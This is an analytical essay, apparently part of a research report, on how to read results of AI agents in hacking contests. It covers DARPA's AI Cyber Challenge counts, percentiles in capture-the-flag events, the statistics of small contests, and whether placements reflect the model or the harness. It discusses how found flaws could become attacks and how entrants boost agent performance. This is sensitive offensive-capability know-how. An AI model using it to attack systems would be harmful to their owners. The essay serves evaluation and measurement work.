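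These rates cover only the two agents tested in the laboratory. In the contest's own statistics, 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' counted as accurate, which suggests that the better finalists did well by comparison. Zhang and colleagues treat the remaining 16% to 21% as semantically incorrect. However, under DARPA's rules a patch could also count as inaccurate because it failed to build or duplicated another one, so the laboratory and contest figures measure somewhat different things.

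A patch scored as accurate in the contest could still have been wrong in ways the scoring didn't detect. The contest tested patches more thoroughly than most projects would, with proofs from every team and a review planned after the round. Even so, the official number of repaired flaws is best understood as the number of repairs that passed the contest's checks.

### Reconciling the counts

DARPA originally put the number of planted flaws at 70. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, shown when it announced the winners, reports that the systems found 54 of them (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), and press reports repeated those percentages. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The numbers found and repaired stayed the same, so the share found rose to 86% and the share repaired to 68%.

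One sentence in the same announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems had identified, but it is a share of all 63. DARPA reports that the share of all flaws repaired rose from 25% in the semifinal to 68% in the final. Most of that increase came from finding more flaws. As a share of the flaws found, repairs rose from 15 of 22 (68%) to 43 of 54 (80%). The two rounds also used different challenges, so even this smaller increase is only a rough guide to how much repair improved.

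The counts of real flaws, meaning those nobody had planted, are harder to reconcile. In August 2025, DARPA announced 18 flaws, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and 11 repairs, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws in ten projects, with 12 repaired. They had the full contest database, which Kudu Dynamics kept updating while they worked, so the organisers probably found the extra seven when they examined the remaining crashes, though neither source confirms this. The later count is more likely to be complete. Both sources report that every finalist found at least one real flaw.

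These discoveries were partly by design, since some challenges contained no planted flaws and tested only whether a system would find a real one. This also explains why the organisers listed one curl task as having zero vulnerabilities, which Stenberg could not understand.

DARPA's cost figure of about $152 per successful task, meaning a proof, patch, report judgment or bundle, also needs care. DARPA compares it with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would mean around 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues' statistics imply only about 430 accurate submissions that counted towards the score, at an average of more than $800. Duplicates probably explain the difference, since Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs of a single flaw would account for more than half of it. Even $800 is cheap for a confirmed flaw or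 a working repair, although it leaves out the two years the teams spent building their systems.

### From a crash to an attack

Finding an unknown flaw and triggering it are the first steps of many attacks, and the contest tested both. An attacker could use the same methods and leave out the repairs. The 25 real flaws are the best evidence of this, because nobody had planted them for the contest. The delta scans are also relevant because open-source projects publish their changes, which give attackers the same hint about where to look.

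The proof scores are a better indication of this ability than the final ranking, in which patches and bundles counted for far more than proofs. They are still imperfect, because Trail of Bits and Theori earned theirs mostly in the first half of the contest, and their totals might have been much higher if their systems had kept running.

A proof in this contest only had to crash the software. Several of the flaws planted in curl made the program use an empty memory address, which usually lets an attacker shut a program down but not take it over. Others, such as the 64-byte overflow, might let an attacker run their own code, but only after getting past modern memory protections. The contest didn't require that step, though its 2016 predecessor did on much simpler programs. Some Java flaws were closer to a usable attack because an input could already make the program run a command the attacker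 chose.

The systems also had advantages an attacker may lack: the source code, a working build, and test drivers that passed input straight to the code under test. In a deployed product, other code might reject the same input before it reached the flaw, or the product might not use the vulnerable function. The contest had no live target, so a system never had to choose whom to attack, get into a network, move through it or avoid detection.

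The weaknesses that lost teams the most points would matter less to an attacker. An attacker can succeed with one real flaw in widely used software, and a system that crashed on the third day might already have found one. The attacker could also have restarted the system.

The contest tested systems built on mid-2025 models. Zhang and colleagues note that models got sharply better at finding and repairing bugs in early 2026, citing Claude Mythos Preview, and expect stronger models to allow much simpler systems. Current models may well be able to prove some of the nine planted flaws that no finalist proved in 2025.

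## What does it mean to beat a given share of human teams?

Petrov and Volkov give two figures for CAI, the best agent at AI vs. Humans: top 5% and top 13%. Both are correct, because CAI's 20th place was in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 active teams, which solved at least one challenge. A percentile depends on which teams are counted and on whether the contest had enough challenges to separate them.

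### Registered and active teams

| Result | Rank | Among registered teams | Among active teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, picoCTF | 297 | top 3% of 10,460 | top 5% of 6,533 |
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 20 | top 5% of 403 | top 13% of 158 |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 859 | top 11% of 8,129 | top 22% of 3,994 |
| Palisade React&Plan, Cyber Apocalypse | 3,199 | top 39% of 8,129 | top 80% of 3,994 |

The last row shows that a percentile among registered teams can mean little. React&Plan solved two of 62 challenges, which put it ahead of 61% of the registered teams but only 20% of the active ones. A team that solved only one easy challenge, on the last day, would still have finished in the top half of registered teams. Of the 7,270 teams that finished below CAI in the same contest, 4,135 had solved nothing.

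The registered total is fine for describing a place on the official scoreboard, but it can't support a claim about skill, because many of those teams may never have opened a challenge. The active total is better for judging skill, but it also excludes teams that tried hard and failed. The fairest denominator would be the number of teams that attempted a challenge, but few organisers publish it. Hack The Box did for NeuroGrid, where about 72% of the registered human-only teams made an attempt. If the share was the same at AI vs. Humans, CAI's 20th place was in about the top 7%. When the number of teams that made an attempt isn't published, it is more honest to give percentiles for both the registered and active totals.

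For a claim about experts, it is better to say how many human teams finished ahead, because neither percentile is much use. At AI vs. Humans, 19 active human teams finished ahead of CAI, and it beat the other 133.

Writers often lose track of which teams are being counted when they repeat a result. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, a white paper from the organisers of picoCTF, repeats Hack The Box's count of 403 human teams, but 403 was the total number of teams registered. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI's peak ranks beat at least 97.8% of teams in all five of its contests. But their table gives its peak rank in AI vs. Humans as sixth of 163, which is ahead of only 96%. Dividing by the 403 registered teams would give 98.5%, so they may have used that total for this contest.

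Some reports also present results against teams as results against individual people. Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI at Cyber Apocalypse outperformed 90% of humans, but it had outranked 89% of registered teams. Those teams averaged 2.3 players, and the scoreboard doesn't show what each player could have done alone. Axios wrote that Claude was outperforming "nearly all of its human competitors" in basic contests. That fits picoCTF, but at AI vs. Humans 29 of the 161 teams finished ahead of Claude. Anthropic made the more cautious claim that Claude often placed in the top 25%.

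More recently, the chief executive of Tenzai, a start-up that sells automated security testing, told SecurityBrief UK that the company's agent performs better than about 99% of the people who enter such competitions, "more than 125,000 human experts". Even if the 99% is right, many of the 125,000 were probably beginners, because most contests let anyone enter.

### The ceiling in AI vs. Humans

Nineteen human teams solved every challenge, so an entry with 19 solves could finish no higher than 20th. It could finish no lower than 33rd. Depending on its speed and on how many teams are counted, an agent with the same solves could have claimed a finish anywhere from the top 5% (20th of 403) to the top 21% (33rd of 158).

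Some of the differences in speed had nothing to do with hacking. Claude started 32 minutes late, a delay of about 1% of the 48-hour contest. But when Anthropic replotted the solves as if Claude had started on time, Claude placed 22nd instead of 30th, and first among the eight AI teams instead of fourth.

The replotted places are hard to reconcile with Palisade's table, which has CAI 20th and Palisade's own Claude Code 21st. An agent that beat both would have come 20th, and one that came 22nd would have been third among the agents at best. CAI's timing also makes the claim of first place doubtful. According to *CAI* (2025), the paper in which Alias Robotics introduced its agent, CAI captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. If the time of the last flag decided ties, then Claude, in fourth, finished at least 30 minutes behind CAI. Starting 32 minutes earlier would have put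 it ahead of CAI only if everyone from 21st to 30th place finished within about two minutes of each other. Anthropic may have used a different version of the scoreboard or a different rule for ties. Either way, a half-hour delay could have lowered Claude by about eight places even if it solved the same challenges.

A ceiling on scores can also make agents look more uniform than they are. *CAI* reports that most AI teams scored around 15,900 points while human scores ranged from about 8,000 to 16,000, and suggests that AI teams are more consistent. But agents of quite different ability would get similar scores if all of them could solve 19 challenges and none could solve the twentieth. Two of the seven agents in Palisade's table solved only 14 challenges.

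Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report a 95% solve rate for the AI teams and 71% for "top human teams". The 95% applies only to the best agents, since Palisade's seven AI teams averaged 87%. Nineteen human teams solved every challenge, so the 71% must come from a much wider group than the top teams.

It has since become more common for several teams to solve every challenge in a contest. In the annual contest behind Hack The Box's benchmark, two teams did so in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026, according to Help Net Security, which notes that the contest's design also changed. When several teams solve everything, the top of the ranking mostly measures speed, as it did at BSidesSF in 2026.

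### Who the human teams were

The human competitors range from school pupils at picoCTF to the teams from leading technology companies that Airbnb invited, so Claude's 39th place among about 180 teams at Airbnb, roughly the top 22%, is arguably a better result than its top 3% finish at picoCTF.

The share of human competitors an AI beats depends on the strength of the field. GPT-5 placed 25th in an elite contest, ahead of 93% of human competitors, according to Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*. It faced much stronger opponents than CAI did at AI vs. Humans, where CAI's figure was slightly higher, at 95%.

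AI vs. Humans was open to anyone. Its listing on CTFtime, a site that ranks hacking teams worldwide, describes the challenges as very easy to medium. It also gives the contest a rating weight of zero, so a good result didn't improve a team's world ranking. Strong teams could still play for fun or prize money, but they had less reason to enter than they did for PlaidCTF.

Teams could reach a high percentile at Cyber Apocalypse with less time together than readers probably imagine. A member of a four-person student team from an Indian university reports in *Cyber Apocalypse 2025 CTF* (2025) that they formed the team in January 2025 and finished 487th in March, in the top 6% of 8,000 teams. They scored 27,100 points to CAI's 19,275. The comparison is unfair to CAI, which played for three hours, and the students may have had plenty of experience before they teamed up.

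Some human teams' ranks are as misleading as CAI's, because people stop early too. A team might solve three challenges on Friday evening and then go away for the weekend. The scoreboard records it as beaten but doesn't show how it would have done with as much effort as the team ranked above it.

Another test in *CAI* shows most clearly how much effort matters. Over seven days, Alias Robotics ran the CAI agent on Hack The Box's practice platform and compared its times with "first blood", the time of the first human to solve each task. On 18 separate challenges, CAI was 346 times as fast in total. On 11 machines, where a player has to break into a whole system, it took about 1.7 times as long as the humans and lost on ten.

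The ratio of 346 comes mostly from three challenges rated "very easy", which account for 95% of the total human time. The humans can't have been racing to solve them. The first human solve of one, SpookyPass, took almost five days, while CAI needed 19 seconds. Without these three challenges, the ratio falls to about 20. The company says that people play the machines much more competitively and that the machines are the more realistic benchmark for CAI. The machines also require longer chains of steps, so effort isn't the only difference between the two sets.

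Researchers who recruit a human comparison group can control much of this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and the time and resources they had. A CTF scoreboard gives the number of teams and the length of the contest. It usually omits participants' qualifications, and the time limit is weak evidence of how long anyone worked.

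### Is a high percentile cheap?

Critics of the Palisade events objected that open sign-up makes a high percentile easy to get, because the organisers only have to attract more beginners. Counting only active teams doesn't solve this. If another 1,000 teams had entered AI vs. Humans, solved the easiest challenge and left, they would have counted as active, and CAI would have finished 20th of 1,158 active teams, in the top 2%, without getting any better.

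A partial answer is that the agents kept pace with veterans on most of the challenges, a comparison that doesn't depend on how many beginners entered. One of these veterans told Petrov and Volkov he was "playing on a couple of internationally-ranked teams with years of experience".

The percentiles can also be recomputed against only the strongest teams. This mostly supports the critics, because the agents of spring 2025 beat many ordinary teams but few, if any, of the best. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI finished behind the entire top 1% of registered teams, or about 81 teams. At picoCTF, Claude finished behind the entire top 1%, or about 105 teams. At AI vs. Humans, the 19 teams ahead of CAI were roughly the top 5% of those registered.

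This objection applies less to the time-horizon estimate. Extra beginners would hardly affect it, because it uses only the top teams' times and kept the same order of magnitude whatever share of teams Petrov and Volkov counted as top. An estimate of roughly an hour that might be off by a factor of three is more informative than a percentile that depends on who registers.

The objection is therefore valid against treating "top 5%" as a measure of expertise, but it doesn't affect the list of challenges the agents solved, which shows what they could do regardless of who else signed up.

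### What 20 challenges can resolve

Even with an ideal human field, a single contest is a small test. Suppose agent A would solve 90% of challenges of a certain kind in the long run and agent B 80%, and each attempts the same number, 20. If every challenge is an independent trial with the same chance of success p, the chance of solving exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k challenges from 20. Working through every pair of scores gives the chance that A comes out ahead.

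| True rates of A and B | A scores higher | Tie | B scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| 90% and 70% | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 90% and 60% | 98% | 1% | 1% |

If agent A's true solve rate is 90% and agent B's is 80%, A fails to outscore B in a quarter of 20-challenge contests. For A to score higher in 95% of contests, B's true rate has to be about 67% or lower. The gap has to be wider when the rates are near 50%, for example 64% against 36%. Two agents' true rates therefore need to differ by roughly 25 percentage points, or five challenges in 20, before the better one almost always wins.

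Someone who sees only the final scores must also rule out luck. CAI solved 19 challenges and React&Plan 14, the widest gap among Palisade's seven agents. No agent solved the twentieth challenge, so CAI solved all 14 that React&Plan did, plus five more. If the two agents were equally good, which of them solved each of those five would be a coin toss. The chance of all five going to the same agent would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A difference of one solve, such as CAI's 19 against Cyagent's 18, is no evidence that one agent is better than the other.

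Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test of n questions will usually detect. For two agents that each try every challenge once, and without matching their results challenge by challenge, it reduces to

δ = 2.8 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and δ is the difference between them. The 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For rates on either side of 50%, 20 challenges are enough to detect a difference of about 40 points, and the 62 at Cyber Apocalypse are enough to detect about 24. Detecting 10 points would take almost 400 challenges. Pairing the results by challenge would make smaller differences detectable. Repeated runs would also help, but a live contest happens only once.

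The formula relies on a normal approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It can give impossible values for scores near 0% or 100%, such as a standard 95% interval of 85% to 105% for 19 solves out of 20. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend for a single score, runs from 76% to 99% for the same result. This overlaps the Wilson interval for React&Plan's 14 solves, which runs from 48% to 85%.

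All these calculations assume that the challenges are a random sample of similar ones and that each result is independent of the others, but neither assumption is quite true. The challenges varied in difficulty, and an agent that repeated the same 20 would probably get a steadier score than the binomial formula implies, because it would solve the easy ones every time. But one fault in a harness can spoil several challenges at once, which makes scores less steady. The contest also covered only cryptography and reverse engineering, so even a precise solve rate would apply only to those.

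The uncertainty looks even larger in ranks. At AI vs. Humans, teams with 20 solves placed in the top 20, those with 19 placed 20th to 33rd, and those with 18 or fewer placed about 34th or lower. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would have had about a 12% chance of placing in the top 20, a 27% chance of placing 20th to 33rd, and a 61% chance of placing about 34th or lower.

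## Can a placement be credited to one developer's model?

A rank reflects a whole entry: the model, the harness, the entrant's preparation, the number of copies running at once, the money and hours available, and any help from people. Entrants choose all of these, and two entries usually differ in several of them, so even a wide gap between two agents doesn't show that one developer has a better model. Some entrants also use models from more than one developer in the same contest. Where every model was Claude, as in Anthropic's own entries, a good placement shows that Claude could place that high, but not how a rival's model would have done under the same conditions.

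### Preparation and tools

Entrants at AI vs. Humans put in very different amounts of work to solve 19 of 20 challenges. According to Petrov and Volkov, Alias Robotics spent about 500 hours developing CAI, while the person behind imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting a research harness called EnIGMA and writing separate Claude Code prompts for cryptography and reverse engineering. The prompts told the model to inspect a challenge before choosing a strategy, discouraged it from guessing flags, and recommended tools that language models find easy to use. Palisade did even less, prompting an ordinary copy of Claude Code to solve CTF challenges.

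The tie doesn't show that the other 483 hours were wasted, because no agent solved the twentieth challenge and a better harness had little room to score higher. A week later, at Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code, whose harness wasn't built for remote machines, solved 5. Both agents probably ran on Claude, since Alias Robotics names Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *CAI* as the model for the experiments that include these two contests. If so, two agents running the same developer's model tied in the first contest, and CAI solved four times as many challenges in the second.

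Palisade's own two agents solved 19 and 14 challenges at AI vs. Humans. Although one organisation entered both, the five-challenge gap could come from the model, the harness or the operator. React&Plan did not use Claude. In the design by Turtayev and colleagues from December 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the actions and o1-preview made the plan. Petrov and Volkov cite that design without mentioning any change. Different people at Palisade ran the two agents.

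The model probably accounts for a good part of a placement. In an experiment for *CAI*, Alias Robotics tried seven models on 23 challenges, all in the same very simple harness, whose only tool ran Linux commands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19, OpenAI's o3-mini 14, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 13 each (DeepSeek with human help on one), OpenAI's GPT-4o 11, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 10 and 8. Each model got only one attempt per challenge, so the differences in the middle of the list mean little. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o is large, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less than two months old and GPT-4o had first been released the previous spring, so the comparison measures release date as well as developer.

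Small details of a harness can matter almost as much as the choice of model. Turtayev and colleagues took their finished agent, which solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, and changed one part at a time.

| Change to the agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o makes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| 10 turns per task instead of 30 | 77 |
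| Older method of reading commands from the model's output | 73 |
| The smaller GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o for reasoning and actions | 71 |

Going back to the older way of reading commands lowered the score by eight tasks, and swapping in a much weaker model lowered it by ten. Someone who saw only the resulting scores, 73 and 71, could not have told which agent had the weaker model.

Anthropic's picoCTF entry contains a similar contrast within a single contest. Axios reports that the researcher began by pasting the first challenge into Claude.ai word for word. The only problem was that he had to download a third-party tool, and Claude then solved the challenge immediately. But Anthropic's chart of the score over time shows that Claude gained points far more slowly through Claude.ai than when it could use Kali Linux directly.

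Claude faced different challenges in each period, and the researcher may not have worked on the contest continuously, so the chart isn't a controlled test. But the cause is fairly obvious, since a person who has to paste in every command and result limits how fast the model can work, and a chat window lacks the debuggers and password crackers that come with Kali Linux. Claude reached 297th place using both arrangements, and it might have finished higher with Kali throughout.

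### Copies and money

An entrant can also rank higher by running more copies of the same model. Suppose an agent needs half an hour for each of 20 challenges. One copy finishes in ten hours, five copies in two hours, and 20 copies in 30 minutes, but they all solve the same number. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at AI vs. Humans, where ties went to the faster team, and afterward wondered how much faster Claude would have been with one copy per challenge.

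By 2026 this had become decisive in easier contests. The Include Security player at BSidesSF ran Claude Opus 4.6 in several windows on a $100-a-month subscription and occasionally steered it. The player solved almost every challenge but finished well outside the top ten, whose teams had software that detected each new challenge and immediately started several agents on it. With scores tied, the advice was to buy more agents and faster computers.

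First place cannot reasonably be credited to OpenAI or Anthropic alone, because the winning team used models from both. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini quickly solved the easiest challenges, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 worked more slowly but reasoned more deeply. A coordinating model passed useful discoveries between agents and restarted agents that seemed stuck.

### One entry, four developers

The best-documented mixed entry is BoxPwnr, which 0ca used to finish fifth on NeuroGrid's AI board with 38 of the 45 flags. 0ca worked in five phases, first dividing all 36 challenges among six machines running xAI's free Grok 4.1 Fast. Later phases used more expensive models on the remaining challenges.

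| Phase | Harness | Model | Challenges solved | Of these, medium or hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoxPwnr | Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | BoxPwnr | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | BoxPwnr | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Cursor, with 0ca taking part | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 (one only partly) | 3 |
| 5 | Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex | 4 | 4 |

Adding up the solves by developer gives Anthropic 12, xAI 8, Google 6 and OpenAI 4. These totals can't be used to rank the models, because each model worked on a different set of challenges. Grok started first, with all 36 available. When GPT-5.1-Codex started on the last day, the other models had already solved 26, including every very easy challenge and all but one of the easy ones. Its four solves were all medium or hard challenges that earlier phases had left unsolved.

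The number of solves credited to each model can depend on the order in which a team runs them. In a hypothetical contest with ten challenges, model A can solve six, model B can solve those six and two more, and model C can solve B's eight and one more. If A goes first, followed by B and then C, they are credited with six, two and one. If C goes first, it is credited with nine and the others with none. The team solves nine challenges either way, so its placement is the same.

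The late models do not necessarily deserve extra credit for solving challenges that others had failed, because agents often fail a challenge once and solve it on the next try. Turtayev and colleagues found that GPT-4o's solves rose from 26 to 43 when they gave it ten attempts instead of one. Sonnet might have solved some of GPT-5.1-Codex's four challenges on a second attempt. The same doubt applies to 0ca's praise for Claude Code as a superior harness for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet solved three challenges in Claude Code that it had not solved in BoxPwnr or Cursor, but it was also getting another attempt at them.

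The existing runs alone can't show whether a placement can be credited to one developer's model. 0ca has published the agents' logs, apart from a few missing ones, so somebody could rerun each model on all 36 challenges.

The amount of human help is uncertain too. 0ca claims 38 flags "without any manual intervention", which conflicts with the human-in-the-loop phase unless the phrase means only that 0ca never worked out a solution alone. In every phase, 0ca also decided when a model had failed and which one should try next. Most scoreboards don't record this kind of strategic help, though with a limited budget it may have mattered as much as any hint.

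### CAI and its supporting models

The winner of the same contest was also a mixture. In *The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag (CTF)*, Alias Robotics explains that CAI normally runs on the company's own model, alias1, and hands over to a model from another developer when alias1 seems unsure. One of the signals it uses is perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a language model is about its own text:

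P = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the output and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i before writing it. If every token had a probability of 0.9, P would be about 1.1. If every token had a probability of 0.5, P would be 2. CAI combines this with alias1's own estimate of its chance of success. When the combined figure crosses a threshold, a supporting model takes over for a set number of steps, and then alias1 resumes. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the figure has to rise above the threshold or fall below it.)

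The company uses Claude Opus 4.5 as its example of a supporting model. Counting alias1 as free, the company calculates that two-step handovers cut costs by 98% compared with using Opus for everything, which implies that Opus processes about 2% of the tokens. With 20-step handovers the saving is 80%, so Opus's share would be about 20%.

The supporting model's 2% share of the tokens doesn't show how much it contributed to the result. CAI calls that model when alias1 is struggling, and a single good idea can then decide whether the agent gets the flag. The supporting model might also contribute nothing, and alias1 might recover by itself. The company could test this by running CAI on the same challenges with the handovers switched off. Its cost comparison includes the combination and Opus alone, but not alias1 alone.

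It isn't clear which models CAI used to earn its 2025 placements. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, just as NeuroGrid was ending, so during the contests CAI almost certainly had other support, which the paper doesn't name. The paper also credits the alias1 architecture with CAI's success in all five of that year's contests. For two of them, AI vs. Humans and Cyber Apocalypse, the same company's earlier paper names Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so readers of the two papers could credit the same 20th place to different developers.

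### Spending in the AI Cyber Challenge

Of these contests, only DARPA's final has public figures for how much each entrant spent on each developer's models. Zhang and colleagues give the amounts, which are rounded here to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Team, in order of finish | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $20,000 | $6,600 | $2,800 | $29,400 |
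| Trail of Bits | $20,600 | $600 | none | $21,100 |
| Theori | $3,100 | $8,200 | $200 | $11,500 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | $7,500 | $3,100 | $1,600 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | $2,600 | $400 | none | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $700 | $400 | none | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | $300 | $400 | under $100 | $600 |

Team Atlanta also spent a little on models from a fourth developer, xAI, and it used a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained further to find relevant code. Every other team used models from at least two developers. Anthropic received about 70% of all the money spent on models, including most of what the top two teams spent. For several reasons, these figures don't show that Anthropic's models won the contest.

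Spending depends on price as well as use. If one model costs five times as much per token as another and both process the same number of tokens, the first accounts for five sixths of the spending. Spending also depends on how a team designed its system. Trail of Bits spent 98% of its model budget with Anthropic but avoided the most expensive reasoning models, because it believed that mid-priced ones would be good enough if the system split the work into small enough steps. Its second place is therefore weak evidence of how capable Anthropic's best models were at the time.

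Much of the scoring also had little to do with language models. 42-b3yond-6ug spent $1,100 on them and relied mainly on conventional fuzzing, yet it had the second-highest score for proving flaws. Trail of Bits spent 19 times as much on models and scored about a quarter less on proofs, but its system stopped working partway through, so neither figure covers the full contest.

Zhang and colleagues think the results on Java software are more meaningful than the totals, because nearly all the Java flaws came up early, when most systems were still running. Theori had the highest proof score on Java, 31.6 points against 27.0 for Team Atlanta and 21.3 for Trail of Bits, and it spent 71% of its model budget with OpenAI. But its lead may not be due to OpenAI's models, because a bug made Team Atlanta's system fail on one whole Java project, and Theori had also designed its system to give its agents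 unusual freedom. Comparing the developers would require running the same system several times and changing only the models.

### Every model in every harness

The standard way to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness is a crossed design, with every model run in every harness on the same challenges, with equal budgets and several repeats. Four models in three harnesses, with 20 challenges and five repeats, would take 1,200 runs. Comparing models within each harness then gives the effect of the model, and comparing harnesses for each model gives the effect of the harness. The repeats show how much of either difference could be due to chance.

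Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, has come fairly close to this. As it explains in *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, it tests combinations of models and harnesses three times on each of 257 security challenges and counts the best attempt. The next table shows some of the overall scores. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex are the programming agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and OpenCode is independent.

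| Model | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 26.2% | 36.8% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 47.0% | 15.5% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 20.6% | 24.6% | 11.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 7.2% | 12.2% | 24.3% |

Opus 4.6 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 21 points in OpenCode and loses by 21 points in Gemini CLI. Opus leads by 3 points in Claude Code, but that is too little to mean much because the weighting makes a single API-security challenge worth about one point. Across the three harnesses that ran both models, Opus averages 36.9% and Gemini 35.7%, which is practically a tie.

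The effect of the model depends on the harness, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two models' changes in score when the harness changes. Moving from Gemini CLI to Claude Code raised Opus by 21.4 points and lowered Gemini by 2.3, so the interaction is 21.4 + 2.3 = 23.7 points. With an interaction that large, any claim about which of the two models is better should specify the harness. However, both Opus and Gemini beat GPT-5.2 in every harness they shared with it.

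The low scores might partly reflect agents that stopped too soon. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for an average of 8.9 minutes in Claude Code but only 3.5 in OpenCode, and Opus averaged 8.2 minutes in Claude Code but 3.7 in Gemini CLI. Wiz set no time limit on challenges, so the agents either ended these runs early themselves or hit a fault. Requiring every agent to keep trying until it had used a fixed budget might shrink the gaps considerably.

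Choosing that budget is hard. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, Alias Robotics' alias2-mini, in five harnesses on 33 challenges from Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks. Each harness had the same time limit for a given challenge.

| Harness | Challenges solved (of 33) | Commands run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | 8,370 | $5,122 |
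| Codex | 15 | 3,437 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | 3,114 | $970 |
| GCAI (a small new harness from Alias Robotics) | 10 | 9,734 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | 386 | $727 |

The highest score is more than double the lowest, though every harness used the same model. The researchers deserve credit for publishing a test in which their own company's prize-winning harness came last. However, CAI's harness had limits of 100 turns and $10 per run, which others lacked. (Its average cost works out at $22 per challenge, so the researchers must have counted costs in two ways.) Although the harnesses had equal time, Claude Code cost three times as much as Codex for the same number of solves. A dollar limit would have favoured Codex, and a command limit might have favoured CAI.

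The harnesses also solved somewhat different challenges. Four of them solved 17 between them. When those four ran side by side and could read each other's findings, they solved 19. Organisers who test a model with a single harness, even the best one available, will underestimate the most it can do.

### Evidence that the harness matters less

Tests on programming tasks suggest that harnesses make less difference than these results imply. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an experiment that ran each of three open-weight models (models anyone can download) with each of three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model explained 2.7% and the harness explained 0.3%.

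Those last two figures sound smaller than they are. When each run either succeeds or fails, most of the variation lies between individual runs, so even an important factor explains only a small share. If the average success rate is p and the success rates of the three harnesses have a standard deviation of s, the harness explains a share of

s² / (p × (1 − p))

If we assume for simplicity that the average success rate is 50%, a 0.3% share of the variance gives a standard deviation, s, of about 2.7 percentage points between harnesses. With three evenly spaced harnesses, the best would be about 7 points ahead of the worst. The same calculation gives a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst models. So the model mattered roughly three times as much as the harness, but 7 points could still move an agent several places in a close contest.

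The harness had a larger effect on token use. One of the models, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. That difference would also affect rank in a contest where the entrant has a fixed budget or ties go to the faster team.

Harnesses may also matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a programming benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Different teams produced these scores, and there is less room to differ near the top of a test, but the trend is consistent with experience in hacking. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), describes researchers replacing complicated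 harnesses with simpler ones as models improved.

Wiz's results show that the trend hasn't finished, at least in security work. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both newer than the models in the survey, and their scores still varied by 21 and 31 points between harnesses. The most likely explanation for the difference is that several good harnesses now give similar results with a strong model, but a model in a poorly matched harness can still fail badly. A high placement in a contest is therefore better evidence about the model than a low one, which might only reflect a poor match.

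*Cochise* proposes a single, simple reference harness that can run any developer's model. This would require far fewer runs than a full crossed design and would remove differences in preparation and human help. But the choice of harness could determine which model ranks first. If Wiz had used OpenCode as its reference, Opus would have looked more than twice as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with Gemini CLI, Gemini would have looked nearly twice as good as Opus. Using two or three reference harnesses from different makers would be a reasonable compromise.

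### What open contests can find

Petrov and Volkov wanted to know how much anyone could get out of current models. Letting entrants build what they like is useful for that purpose, even though it mixes the model's contribution with others. A real attacker would also pick the best model, improve the harness, run many copies and step in when the agent got stuck. A test with a fixed harness measures something narrower and may miss abilities that a motivated outsider would find in a weekend.

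OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) makes the same point about the company's own tests. Each model got 16 attempts at every CTF exercise, but the card still describes the results as probable lower bounds because better harnesses or elicitation could raise them substantially.

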